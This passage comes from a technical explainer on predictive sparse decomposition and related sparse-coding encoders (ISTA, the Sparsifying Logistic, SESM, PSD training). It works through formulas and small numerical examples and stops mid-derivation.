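# Predictive sparse decomposition and encoders trained to predict sparse codes

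## What is sparse coding, and why was a fast encoder wanted?

Predictive sparse decomposition (PSD) is a machine learning method for describing images or other data as combinations of a few learned patterns. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun introduced it at New York University in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (2008). PSD builds on sparse coding, an older technique that produces compact descriptions but needs a slow numerical search to find each one. PSD and related methods train a small neural network to predict the result of this search, so that after training, one quick calculation can replace it.

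### Codes and dictionaries

A 12-by-12-pixel patch of a photograph can be written as a vector x of 144 brightness values. Sparse coding reconstructs the patch as a weighted sum of patterns of the same size, called atoms. The atoms are the columns of a matrix D, called the dictionary. The weights form a vector z, called the code, so the reconstruction is Dz. A code is sparse when most of its entries are zero, which means the sum uses only a few atoms.

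Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, call a dictionary overcomplete when it has more code units than the input has effective dimensions. The number of effective dimensions is usually well below the pixel count because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found that about 47 directions hold 95% of the variation in patches of 9 × 9 pixels, so a dictionary of 64 atoms was already overcomplete for these patches, even though each has 81 pixels.

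When there are more atoms than pixels, the system x = Dz has more unknowns than equations, so any input that the atoms can rebuild exactly has infinitely many exact codes. For example, suppose the input is the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.8) and the three atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The codes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both rebuild the input exactly, and so does any weighted average of them, such as (0.3, 0.4, 0.5).

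Something has to pick one code from the many. The obvious rule is to take the code with the fewest non-zero entries, but finding it means searching through combinations of atoms, which is hopeless for large dictionaries. The usual substitute is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, written ‖z‖₁. It leads to the sparse coding objective:

E(x, z) = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error, the second penalizes activity in the code, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The exact code for an input is the z that minimizes E. In the two-pixel example, the absolute values sum to 1.4 for the first code, 1.2 for the blend and 1.0 for the code with a single active atom, so the penalty is smallest for the single atom. The penalty also shrinks that atom's coefficient slightly. With λ = 0.1, the exact code is (0, 0, 0.9), which has a small reconstruction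 error but a lower penalty.

Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, calls an expression of this kind an energy function. Its value, the energy, is low when an input and a code fit each other and high when they do not. Olshausen also interprets the function in terms of probability, with the error term corresponding to Gaussian noise in the image and the penalty to a prior belief that coefficients are mostly near zero. Turning energies into probabilities requires normalizing them over all possibilities. Ranzato, in *research projects*, a summary of his own work, attributes the appeal of energy-based models in high dimensions to the freedom to skip this step. The New York group thought about sparse coding in terms of energies.

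### Learning the dictionary

Designers can choose the atoms by hand, but sparse coding became interesting when researchers learned them from data. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996), Olshausen and Field learned atoms from photographs of landscapes. They wanted to explain why each simple cell, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, responds to edges at a particular place, orientation and scale.

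Their procedure nests one minimization inside another. For each patch, the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the code with the lowest energy. It then holds the codes fixed and adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error. Each atom changes by a small multiple of the residual, x − Dz, times its coefficient, so it changes only in response to patches in which it is active. For a run with 192 atoms on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, Olshausen and Field updated the atoms after every 100 patches and reached a stable dictionary after about 4,000 updates, which required a separate search for each of about 400,000 patches.

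Most of the resulting atoms look like short pieces of edge. Much like the simple cells, they are localized, oriented and tuned to a particular scale. Later papers compare them to Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out under a bell-shaped window. On similar patches, principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, instead produces patterns that spread over the whole patch. Olshausen and Field (1996) argue in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* that this is because principal components depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels, while capturing an oriented line requires the joint statistics of at least three.

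Alternating between codes and atoms is sensible because each half of the problem is convex, so it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. *Efficient sparse coding algorithms* (Lee, Battle and colleagues, 2006) points out that the objective is convex in the codes when the dictionary is fixed, and convex in the dictionary when the codes are fixed. It is not convex in both together, so alternating is not guaranteed to find the best dictionary.

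The algorithm also needs to limit the length of the atoms. Doubling an atom and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the penalty, so without a limit the algorithm could keep enlarging the atoms and shrinking the code until the penalty had no effect. Lee and colleagues set a maximum length for each atom. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues rescale every atom to length one, or unit norm, after each update, which is the common practice. In 1996, Olshausen and Field instead adjusted the lengths so that every coefficient kept the same variance, though Olshausen thought the normalization "rather ad hoc".

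### Searching for a code

Even when the dictionary is known, encoding each new input requires solving a minimization problem. If the atoms were all at right angles to one another, a short formula would solve it. But the atoms in an overcomplete dictionary overlap, so the right coefficient for one depends on the coefficients of the others.

The simplest method that reaches the exact code is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, describe it as a baseline for their own work. It starts from a code of zeros and repeats four operations:

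1. Compute the residual r = x − Dz, the part of the input that the current code fails to rebuild.
2. Compute Dᵀr, which gives one number per atom and measures how well that atom matches the residual.
3. Take a step, u = z + Dᵀr/L. The constant L exceeds the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which keeps the step short enough not to overshoot.
4. Apply the soft threshold: move every entry of u towards zero by λ/L, and set it to zero if it is smaller than that. In symbols, zᵢ = sign(uᵢ) · max(|uᵢ| − λ/L, 0).

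The first three operations are an ordinary gradient step on the reconstruction error. The fourth accounts for the penalty and produces the exact zeros. The algorithm stops when the code barely changes from one round to the next.

The two-pixel example shows why this can take many steps. With λ = 0.1 and L = 2.5, the first step gives the code (0.20, 0.28, 0.36). All three atoms are active because all three resemble the input. The exact code uses only the third, so the other two coefficients must shrink to zero. But once the reconstruction is nearly right, the residual is small, and only the small effect of the threshold is left to shrink them. They fall by about 0.005 and 0.006 per step, and reach zero at steps 52 and 58 respectively.

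Gregor and LeCun also write the four operations as a single line, z ← h(Wx + Sz), where h is the soft threshold, W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L. The entries of S off the diagonal are the overlaps between pairs of atoms with the sign reversed. An active unit therefore pushes down other units whose atoms resemble its own, and the repeated multiplication by S carries out this competition. (The same line later became the blueprint for unrolled encoders, networks whose layers copy a few steps of the algorithm.)

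Beck and Teboulle (2009) write in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* that ISTA is "known to converge quite slowly". Their faster version, FISTA, adds a momentum term that carries part of the previous change into the next one. According to Gregor and LeCun, FISTA still needs several dozen steps to produce accurate codes.

Other exact methods exploit the structure of the problem. Feature-sign search, which Lee and colleagues developed at Stanford, uses the fact that only the absolute values make the problem hard to solve directly. If one knew which coefficients were positive, negative or zero, each absolute value would become a linear term, and solving a system of linear equations would give the code. The algorithm guesses the signs, solves the equations, corrects the guess and repeats. Lee and colleagues prove that it reaches the exact code in a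 finite number of steps. Li and Osher's version of coordinate descent changes one coefficient at a time, always picking the one that would change most. Each change takes very little computation because it involves a single column of the overlap matrix. In 2010 Gregor and LeCun reported a common view that it was the fastest algorithm available, or close to it.

### What the search costs

A PSD-style encoder does one matrix multiplication and then applies a simple function to each output. For a patch of 144 pixels and a code of 256 units, this takes 144 × 256, or about 37,000, multiplications. An ISTA step multiplies by the dictionary twice, once to compute the reconstruction and once to compare the residual with the atoms, so it takes about 74,000. Fifty steps take 3.7 million, or 100 times as many as the encoder.

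The ratio is a rough guide, because an implementation can skip the zeros in the code so that the search needs less computation, and coordinate descent reduces the difference further. Gregor and LeCun timed coordinate descent run to convergence against a single encoder pass on images of handwritten digits. The search took about 4.6 times as long with one code of 784 units for the whole image. It took about 37 times as long with 25 overlapping patches per image and 256 units for each, partly because a computer can process the encoder's multiplications for many patches efficiently in one batch. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found PSD more than 100 times as fast as feature-sign search.

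A recognition system has to repeat this extra computation across the image, because every patch needs its own search. The system that Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested computes codes at 128 × 128 positions, which means 16,384 searches for one small grey-scale image. At the sizes used in the count above, the encoder would need about 600 million multiplications for the whole image, while running fifty steps of ISTA for each patch would need about 60 billion.

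Timings from the period also suggest that sparse coding was too slow for real-time use. Lee and colleagues ran feature-sign search on 100 image patches of 196 pixels each, with a dictionary of 512 atoms, and it finished in 2.16 seconds on a 2 GHz processor. The nearest competitor took 3.62 seconds and a general-purpose solver took 388. Feature-sign search was an advance, and it was fast enough for learning dictionaries in a laboratory. But at about 22 milliseconds per patch, 16,384 patches would take almost six minutes. A smaller dictionary would shorten the wait, but probably not to the fraction of a second that live video allows. Ranzato, who also worked on visual features for a robot navigation project, names real-time use as a benefit of computing codes without iteration.

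### Encoders and amortized inference

The dictionary provides a linear decoder, z → Dz, which maps codes to inputs and takes little compute. An encoder f(x) maps an input to a code in a fixed number of operations. Ordinary sparse coding has no such encoder. The code is a free variable for each example, and it can be found only by running an inner loop of optimization (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012, *Representation Learning*).

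Training an encoder replaces those separate searches with one learned function. Researchers now call this amortized inference, where inference means finding the code for an input, and the computation used in training is spread, or amortized, over every later input. The approach is attractive because, as Gregor and LeCun explain, an encoder only has to do well on inputs that resemble its training data, whereas ISTA has to work for any input. Natural image patches are a small and regular part of all possible patches. The same restriction is a risk, since training doesn't guarantee that the encoder will produce good codes for unfamiliar inputs.

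Learned networks for inference existed well before 2006. The Helmholtz machine, which Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 1995, paired a model that generates data with a learned "recognition" model that infers hidden causes from the data. A year later, Olshausen showed that sparse coding amounts to using a recognition distribution concentrated on a single code, but he still found each image's code by minimization.

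The New York group came to the encoder by comparing two existing kinds of model. In the talk *Efficient Learning of Sparse Overcomplete Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006) credited Olshausen and Field's method with a simple learning algorithm but listed "Inference is expensive" among its limitations. The other model, the product of experts, computes its features directly from the input, so inference is fast, but training takes a lot of computation because it relies on drawing samples from the model. The group proposed putting an encoder and a decoder into the same energy function to combine the easy learning of the first model with the fast inference of the second.

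## How did the models of 2006 and 2007 combine an encoder with a search for the code?

Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues published the combined model in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (2006). Its encoder multiplies the input by a matrix of filters, and its decoder adds up atoms as in sparse coding. An ordinary autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, passes the encoder's output straight to the decoder. The 2006 model instead makes the code a separate variable between the two. The encoder supplies a first guess, and the model then searches briefly for a better code nearby.

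The energy of the model has two terms:

E(x, z) = ½‖z − f(x)‖² + ½‖x − Dz̄‖²

The first term is the code prediction energy, the squared distance between the code and the encoder's output. The second is the reconstruction energy. The decoder works from z̄, a sparse version of the code produced by a function called the Sparsifying Logistic. The energy contains no penalty on active units, so this function must produce all the sparsity.

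The weight of the first term determines what kind of model this is. With a weight of zero, the encoder has no influence on the code and the model is a decoder with a search, like Olshausen and Field's. With a very large weight, the code has to equal the encoder's prediction and the model becomes an autoencoder. Ranzato and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight.

### The Sparsifying Logistic

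For code unit i and training sample k, the function is:

z̄ᵢ(k) = η exp(βzᵢ(k)) / ζᵢ(k), where ζᵢ(k) = η exp(βzᵢ(k)) + (1 − η) ζᵢ(k − 1)

The quantity ζ is a running average of exp(βz) for one unit, with older samples given progressively less weight. The unit's output is the share of this average that comes from the current sample, so it lies between 0 and 1 and is large only when the unit's input is well above its recent level. The setting η determines how rarely the unit responds, and β determines how close the output is to binary.

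For image patches, Ranzato and colleagues used η = 0.02 and β = 1. With these values, a unit whose input has been constant for a long time outputs 0.02. Suppose that constant input is 0, so the running average is 1. If the input jumps to 5 on the next patch, the numerator becomes 0.02 × e⁵, or 2.97, the running average rises to 2.97 + 0.98 = 3.95, and the output is about 0.75. If the input drops back to 0 on the following patch, the output falls to 0.005, because the running average still includes the jump. If the input stays at 5 instead, the output falls to 0.43 on the second patch and 0.31 on the third, and it eventually returns to 0.02.

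A unit therefore cannot stay active for long, and the formula also limits its average activity. Rearranging it gives 1 − z̄(k) = (1 − η) ζ(k − 1)/ζ(k). If we multiply this over many samples, all the running averages cancel except the first and the last. As long as the running average doesn't drift, the geometric mean of 1 − z̄ is therefore 1 − η. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean, so the unit's average output is at most η. With 200 units and η = 0.02, the outputs for a patch add up to at most 4 on average.

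This limit applies to each unit over successive samples, not to the units within one sample, because the formula for one unit doesn't include the others. If all 200 units jumped by 5 on the same patch, all 200 would output 0.75. Units affect each other only through the reconstruction error, which rises if too many atoms contribute. Ranzato and colleagues considered it an advantage to limit activity over samples, because methods that limit it within a sample usually need an extra normalization to prevent the same few units from being active every time. The Sparsifying Logistic makes every unit active on some samples.

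Some units, however, have to be active all the time to represent the average brightness of a patch, so the group capped ζ at 10⁹ during training, which allows a unit with a very large input to stay on. After training, they froze ζ for every unit, which makes the function an ordinary logistic curve with a fixed threshold. For the unit in the example, the threshold would be about 3.9. Without this step, the code for a patch would depend on which patches came before it.

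### Training with a free code

For each training sample, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. Compute the encoder's prediction, f(x).
2. Starting from this prediction, reduce the energy by gradient descent on the code, with all weights fixed.
3. Hold the resulting code fixed and take one gradient step on the weights of the encoder and the decoder.

The third step is simple because a known code splits the problem into two ordinary least-squares problems, one fitting the encoder to map x to the code and the other fitting the decoder to map the sparse version of the code back to x. Ranzato and colleagues compare the procedure to expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm that alternates between estimating hidden variables and updating parameters. Both energy terms influence the code that the search finds, so over time the system settles on codes that rebuild the input well and that the encoder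 can predict. Good predictions also shorten the search, which took an average of 4 iterations after the first few thousand samples, against a permitted maximum of 100.

Setting the code equal to the encoder's output and training everything by backpropagation would have been simpler, but Ranzato and colleagues report that this fails. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the Sparsifying Logistic, βz̄(1 − z̄), before the signal reaches the encoder. When β is 1, the slope for a unit with an output of 0.02 is about 0.02, compared with a maximum of 0.25. Because the code is sparse, the slope is this small for almost all units almost all of the time, so the encoder's filters barely change.

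The same flat curve affects the search over codes, so it isn't obvious why the search should do better. Ranzato and colleagues "surmise" that having far more code values than encoder weights to adjust makes the minimization better conditioned and less likely to end in a poor local minimum. In their experiment on image patches, the encoder had 28,800 weights, while the codes for all the training patches had 20 million values in total.

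A small calculation suggests a more concrete reason. Suppose the encoder predicts 0 for a unit with a threshold of 3.9, and the input is exactly this unit's atom, which has length 5. Backpropagation would give the encoder an error signal of 0.48. The search starts with the same weak pull, but as the code rises, the curve gets steeper and the pull gets stronger, until the code settles at about 3.55. The encoder's error is then 3.55, about seven times the signal from backpropagation. The effect depends on the strength of the initial pull. With an atom of length 2, the code would stop at 0.08, and the search would gain almost nothing over backpropagation.

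Later evidence suggests that the search matters less in other designs. In his 2009 doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning of Feature Hierarchies*, Ranzato trained PSD with and without the search. PSD has a different encoder and penalizes active units directly. He concluded that the search was crucial when the code was highly overcomplete and unnecessary otherwise.

### Results on patches and digits

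The first experiment used 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from photographs. Learning 200 filters took less than half an hour on a 2 GHz processor, and the filters were close to their final form after a few minutes. Ranzato and colleagues prepared the images only by subtracting the overall mean and dividing by a constant, whereas earlier methods usually needed whitening, which removes the correlations between pixels. Most of the learned atoms were edges much like those of Olshausen and Field. The encoder's filters were nearly identical to the decoder's atoms except for a scale factor, although nothing in the energy required this.

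The group then trained a code of 196 units on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The atoms became straight and curved pen strokes. The outputs of the Sparsifying Logistic are never negative, so the decoder can only add strokes. It could rebuild most digits from a few strokes.

To test whether the features helped with recognition, Ranzato and colleagues trained 50 filters on patches of 5 × 5 pixels from MNIST and used them as the initial first layer of a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image. They kept this layer fixed for the first 10 passes through the training data and then trained the whole network as usual. For comparison, they trained the same network from random initial weights. The test errors were:

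| Training images | Random first layer | Learned first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.01% | 0.89% |
| 60,000 | 0.70% | 0.60% |
| 60,000 plus 550,000 distorted copies | 0.49% | 0.39% |

The last figure was the lowest error that anyone had reported on MNIST, but the previous record was 0.40%, a difference of one image in the test set of 10,000. Ranzato and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant. The gains from the learned filters are also small, at 10 to 12 images in each row. Chance could easily produce any one of these gains, but the fact that all three rows show one is some evidence for the method. The size of the network made a bigger difference. LeNet-5, an earlier network with a similar design but far fewer filters, had an error of 0.95% with 60,000 training images, while the larger network reached 0.70% starting from random weights.

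This experiment tests the encoder's filters but not its predicted codes. The network used the filters as initial weights, which later training could change. Ranzato and colleagues describe the trained encoder's predictions as accurate but did not measure how far the predicted codes were from those the search would have found.

### Limiting the code to avoid a flat energy

Training in the 2006 model only lowers the energy of the training samples. If the code has more units than the input has pixels and nothing restricts it, the decoder can learn to rebuild any input, including random noise. The energy is then close to zero for every input, so it can't be used to tell a photograph from noise, and the code has captured nothing specific to photographs.

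Probabilistic models avoid this by normalization. Let F(x) be the energy of an input with its best code, so F(x) is the minimum of E(x, z) over z. If the probability of an input is proportional to exp(−F(x)), maximizing the likelihood of the training data means minimizing

F(x) + log ∫ exp(−F(y)) dy

averaged over the training samples. The integral is called the partition function and covers all possible inputs y. Minimizing its logarithm raises the energy of other inputs, especially those that have a low energy, so the surface can't become flat. But the integral is usually impossible to compute. A 12-by-12 patch with 256 grey levels has about 10³⁴⁷ possible values.

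Geoffrey Hinton's contrastive divergence, a widely used shortcut, raises the energy only at randomly generated points near the training samples. In *A Unified Energy-Based Framework for Unsupervised Learning* (2007), Ranzato, Boureau and colleagues argue that training often doesn't need to raise the energy of particular points at all. A model can rebuild only inputs for which it has a suitable code. If few codes are available, few inputs can have low energy, so when training gives low energy to the training samples, the energy has to be higher elsewhere.

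Several older methods limit the information in the code. K-means clustering represents each input by the nearest of N prototypes, so only N points can have zero energy. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses a code with fewer dimensions than the input, so only the points on a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent can have zero energy. A sparse code also limits the information, and it does so even when the code has more dimensions than the input.

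Ranzato and colleagues illustrated the argument with 10,000 points along a spiral in a square. PCA with one code unit gave low energy along a straight line rather than the spiral, and with two units it gave zero energy everywhere. With K-means and 20 prototypes, the low-energy region followed the spiral but had a separate dip at each prototype. An autoencoder with 20 hidden units and no restriction on its code produced a flat or nearly flat energy surface. The 2006 model, also with 20 units, produced a smooth groove of low energy along the spiral. Each of its units carried 0.14 bits of information on average, about as much as a binary variable that is on for 2% of the samples.

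The group also trained the autoencoder by maximum likelihood, which is feasible in two dimensions because a sum over a grid of 101 × 101 points can approximate the integral. Training was slow, and the reconstructions were worse than those of the other methods. Ranzato and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to the energy of every input leaves the likelihood unchanged, so maximizing it does not directly train the model to reconstruct its training data well. They also caution against drawing broad conclusions from the spiral, since the difficulties of unsupervised learning arise in high dimensions.

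### How far the argument goes

Ranzato later proved part of the argument for sparse coding models that may use at most d atoms for each input, where d is smaller than the number of independent directions among the atoms. His theorem states that, for a sufficiently small energy threshold, the volume of inputs below the threshold shrinks as d gets smaller. The two-pixel example from the previous section shows why. A code that may use only one of the three atoms can rebuild only points on three lines, while a code that may use two can rebuild every point in the plane.

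The theorem concerns how much of the input space has low energy, but not which inputs have it or how their energies compare. It also assumes a strict limit on the number of active units in each code, which the 2006 model does not have. The model's units are rarely active on training data, but an unusual input could activate many of them at once. For example, a 3 laid over a 7 is not a digit, but the strokes of the two digits might together rebuild it quite well. Ranzato and colleagues write that low energy "cannot possibly be assigned to other points", which is too strong for a limit that holds only on average. In a paper later in 2007, Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun were more careful and called the approach a "crude approximation" of maximum likelihood.

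Treating the reconstruction error as an energy is also a problem in itself. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio studied autoencoders whose training penalizes sensitivity to small changes in the input. They proved that with enough capacity and data, the difference between an input and its reconstruction indicates the slope of the log probability density at that input. The slope is zero at a peak of the density, where the error should be low, but also at the bottom of a valley between two peaks, so an improbable input can have a low error too. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a low reconstruction error does not imply a high estimated probability, and *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), an overview of the field, likewise advises against using the error as an energy. The proof does not cover models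 with a free sparse code, but it does show that a model can avoid a flat energy surface and still give low energies to improbable inputs.

In the 2007 framework paper, Ranzato and colleagues also tested the model on removing noise from images. They gave the encoder noisy patches of 8 × 8 pixels and trained the decoder to produce the clean versions. On five standard test images with three levels of noise, their method did best on one image at every level, and a wavelet method by Portilla and colleagues did best on the other four. This is a respectable result for a model that needs only two matrix multiplications and a simple function per patch. However, it reveals little about the energy surface, because a system that learns to map noisy patches to clean ones does not need an energy that is low for clean images. In his thesis, Ranzato listed this kind of training as an example of a method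 that is not energy-based.

Feature learning may not require an accurate probability model. Ranzato argues that maximum likelihood is the right criterion for estimating densities, as in data compression, but that most applications need only useful features or a rough idea of where the data lie. By this standard, a sparse code is sufficient if it prevents the model from copying its input.

### The Sparse Encoding Symmetric Machine

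The Sparsifying Logistic was awkward in some respects. It needed running averages and a cap on them, and the algorithm could not train these quantities by gradient descent like the other parameters. Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun replaced it in *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks* (2007) with a model called the Sparse Encoding Symmetric Machine (SESM). It again treats the code as a free variable, but it has an explicit sparsity penalty, and the encoder and the decoder share one matrix of weights. The encoder is f(x) = Dᵀx + b, and the loss is:

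‖x − D l(z) − c‖² + α‖z − f(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ log(1 + l(zᵢ)²) + ρ‖D‖₁

Here l is a fixed logistic function that maps each code entry to a value between 0 and 1, and b and c are learned offsets. The function is steep enough that most values are close to 0 or 1. The first two terms are the reconstruction error and the prediction term, and Ranzato and colleagues always set α to 1. The third term adds a penalty for each active unit, up to about 0.69λ for a unit that is fully on. These penalties add up over the units, so unlike the Sparsifying Logistic, SESM discourages codes with many active units for the same input. The last term penalizes large weights, which reduces noise in the atoms and makes them more localized.

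Sharing the weights also keeps the atoms from growing without limit, which ordinary sparse coding prevents by rescaling them. Ranzato and colleagues object that rescaling makes it unclear which function the algorithm is minimizing. In SESM, the atoms are also the encoder's filters, so if they grow, the encoder's outputs grow too, and the prediction term pulls the code towards these larger values. Large activations combined with long atoms overshoot the input, which increases the reconstruction error. Training therefore finds a suitable length for the atoms without rescaling, and plain gradient descent can update every parameter. Sharing the weights probably restricts the model little, since the encoder and decoder of the 2006 model learned nearly the same filters without sharing them.

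Training again alternates between a search for the code and one gradient step on the weights. After training, the encoder alone supplies the code. On MNIST, Ranzato and colleagues judged the reconstructions from these predicted codes to be very good. They then trained a second SESM, with 10 units and a stronger sparsity penalty, on the codes from the first. Although training used no labels, the second layer's units came to resemble prototypes of the ten digits. The result depended somewhat on the random initial weights. In some runs, two units represented different shapes of a 9 and no unit represented a 4.

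### Reconstruction error and recognition

Ranzato and colleagues compared SESM with PCA and with the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), the building block of Hinton's deep belief networks. Like SESM, an RBM uses the same weights in both directions, followed by a logistic function. But its units switch on and off at random, and it learns by contrastive divergence instead of a sparsity penalty. The noise in its code may also help keep the energy from becoming flat, because a noisy unit can carry less information.

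All three models learned codes of 200 units from 20,000 MNIST digits. The group rounded the code values to either 5 or 256 levels and measured how well the decoder could rebuild each digit from the rounded code. They also estimated the entropy of the codes, the number of bits needed to store them. They then trained the same linear classifier on the codes from each model, with 10, 100 or 1,000 labelled examples per digit.

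PCA had the lowest reconstruction error of the three when codes were rounded to 256 levels, but the highest with 5 levels, because its codes rely on precise values. The RBM worked well even with coarse rounding, since its training had exposed it to noise. SESM seemed to offer the best compromise between error and entropy. In the classification test, the RBM was competitive with few labels. SESM did best with more labels, at an intermediate level of sparsity where reconstruction was somewhat less accurate but entropy was lower. At the same classification error, the RBM's codes needed more bits than SESM's.

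The model with the lowest reconstruction error did not have the lowest classification error. This is plausible because a good reconstruction has to preserve every detail that affects the pixels, including slant and stroke thickness, which are of little use for identifying the digit. The lowest classification error came from the codes with the best compromise between reconstruction error and entropy. Ranzato and colleagues could not explain why, called it a "coincidence" and left it to future work. The evidence comes from one set of digits and one simple classifier. The entropy estimate also treats the units as independent, so it overstates the size of codes whose units tend to be active together.

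## How does predictive sparse decomposition learn its dictionary and its encoder together?

The models of 2006 and 2007 passed the code through a logistic function before decoding it. PSD drops this function and returns to the linear decoder and the absolute-value penalty of ordinary sparse coding. It keeps the free code that sits between the encoder and the decoder. For one input, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues minimize

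L(x, z) = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + α‖z − f(x)‖²

The first two terms are the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The third is the prediction term from the earlier models, with weight α.

Unlike the sparse coding objective given earlier, this one has no factor of ½ on the reconstruction error. Doubling the earlier objective gives ‖x − Dz‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁, so a λ of 0.4 in PSD has the same effect as a λ of 0.2 in the earlier objective.

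The encoder is

f(x) = G tanh(Wx + b)

Each row of W is the filter for one code unit, and b holds one offset per unit. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. G is a diagonal matrix, so it multiplies each unit's output by a separate gain. For patches of 12 × 12 pixels and 256 code units, D and W have 36,864 weights each, while b and the diagonal of G add only 256 numbers each.

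### Gains and the choice of non-linearity

The gains are necessary because training keeps every atom at length 1 and tanh never exceeds 1. In one experiment, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues scaled patches of 9 × 9 pixels to a standard deviation of 1, which gives a typical patch a length of about 9. To rebuild a vector of that length from atoms of length 1, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to at least 9. Without gains, no predicted coefficient could exceed 1, so this would take at least nine active units, and usually many more because the atoms point in different directions. With a gain of 5, one unit can contribute almost 5. Bengio and colleagues describe a simpler variant that has no gains and uses the transpose of D as W, but its outputs can't exceed 1.

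Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also argue that a linear encoder can't produce sparse codes for an overcomplete dictionary, because the atoms overlap. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the exact code for each atom has a single nonzero coefficient of 0.9. Suppose a linear encoder gives the correct codes for the first two atoms, (0.9, 0, 0) and (0, 0.9, 0). The third atom is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so the encoder has to output (0.54, 0.72, 0) for it instead of the exact code, (0, 0, 0.9). Adding offsets can correct the codes for these three atoms, but not for their negatives as well. Reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of its exact code, and a linear encoder with an offset can do this only if the offset is zero. Ranzato adds that linear filters capture at most the correlations between pairs of pixels.

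The slope of tanh is steepest at zero, where most units in a sparse code should be, so these units still receive a strong learning signal. The Sparsifying Logistic of 2006 was almost flat there, which kept its encoder from learning by backpropagation. But a tanh unit outputs zero only if its filter's response and its offset cancel exactly. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (2016) calls the choice of tanh "not particularly well justified" for this reason. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) also points out that tanh doesn't produce exactly sparse codes, and suggests using shrinkage functions instead.

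Shrinkage has the opposite problem because the soft threshold is flat around zero. Ranzato notes that filters whose responses stay in that range might never change. When he tested encoders of this kind, he used a smoothed version with a small slope near zero.

In *Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network with Local Receptive Fields* (2010), Gregor and LeCun proposed another compromise, the "double tanh". It replaces tanh(y) with tanh(y + u) + tanh(y − u), where the learned number u sets the width of a nearly flat stretch around zero. With u = 2, a response of y = 0.5 produces 4% of the unit's maximum output, compared with 46% for an ordinary tanh. They found that the double tanh roughly halved the prediction error in a network with as many code units as pixels.

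### One training step

PSD follows the training procedure of the 2006 model and adds a rescaling of the atoms. Write r = x − Dz for the reconstruction residual, e = z − f(x) for the encoder's error and h = tanh(Wx + b) for the encoder's output before the gains. For each input, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute f(x) and set z = f(x).
2. Keep all parameters fixed and reduce L by gradient descent on z. The gradient is −2Dᵀr + λ sign(z) + 2αe.
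3. Keep the resulting code fixed and take one gradient step of size η on all the parameters:
   - D ← D + 2η r zᵀ
   - gᵢ ← gᵢ + 2ηα eᵢhᵢ
   - bᵢ ← bᵢ + 2ηα eᵢgᵢ(1 − hᵢ²)
   - wᵢ ← wᵢ + 2ηα eᵢgᵢ(1 − hᵢ²) x
4. Divide each atom by its length.

Here gᵢ is the gain of unit i, and wᵢ is its filter, the i-th row of W. The dictionary update is the same as Olshausen and Field's. The other three updates are ordinary regression steps that move the encoder's output towards the code from step 2.

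Kavukcuoglu and colleagues use gradient descent for the search but note that any other optimizer would work. Gradient descent isn't ideal because the sign term in the gradient jumps at zero, and coefficients tend to hover around zero instead of settling there. Stacking √α f(x) below x gives a longer input vector, and stacking √α times the identity matrix below D gives a taller dictionary. The full objective then has the form of ordinary sparse coding, so exact methods from the first section, such as FISTA or feature-sign search, can minimize it.

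The parameter step treats the code as a constant, even though changing the parameters also changes the best code. This is valid because a complete search minimizes L over z, so a small change in the code has no first-order effect on L. In practice the search may stop early, and Gregor and LeCun ran it for a fixed number of steps.

*Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) describes a different way to train an encoder whose output is the starting point for a search. The method backpropagates the final loss through the refinement steps into the encoder. This trains the encoder to choose starting points that lead the search to a low loss, whereas PSD trains it to output the result of the search. PSD's approach makes sense if the encoder will later be used without a search.

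The rescaling in step 4 is still necessary, because the prediction term doesn't stop the atoms from growing. If the atoms doubled in size and the code halved, the gains could halve as well, and the prediction term would fall by three quarters. SESM prevented this by sharing its weights, but PSD's encoder has its own weights.

After training, one can encode an input by running the search again to find the code that minimizes L, or by using f(x) directly. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues call the first method "optimal inference", but its result, the PSD-optimal code, usually differs from the exact code because L still includes the prediction term. Ranzato used the search during training and the encoder alone afterwards.

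### How a prediction changes one coefficient

A case with one pixel, one atom and one code unit shows what the prediction term does. Let D = 1, x = 1 and λ = 0.4, and suppose the encoder predicts 0.5. For positive z, the objective is

(1 − z)² + 0.4z + α(z − 0.5)²

and setting its derivative to zero gives

z = (0.8 + 0.5α) / (1 + α)

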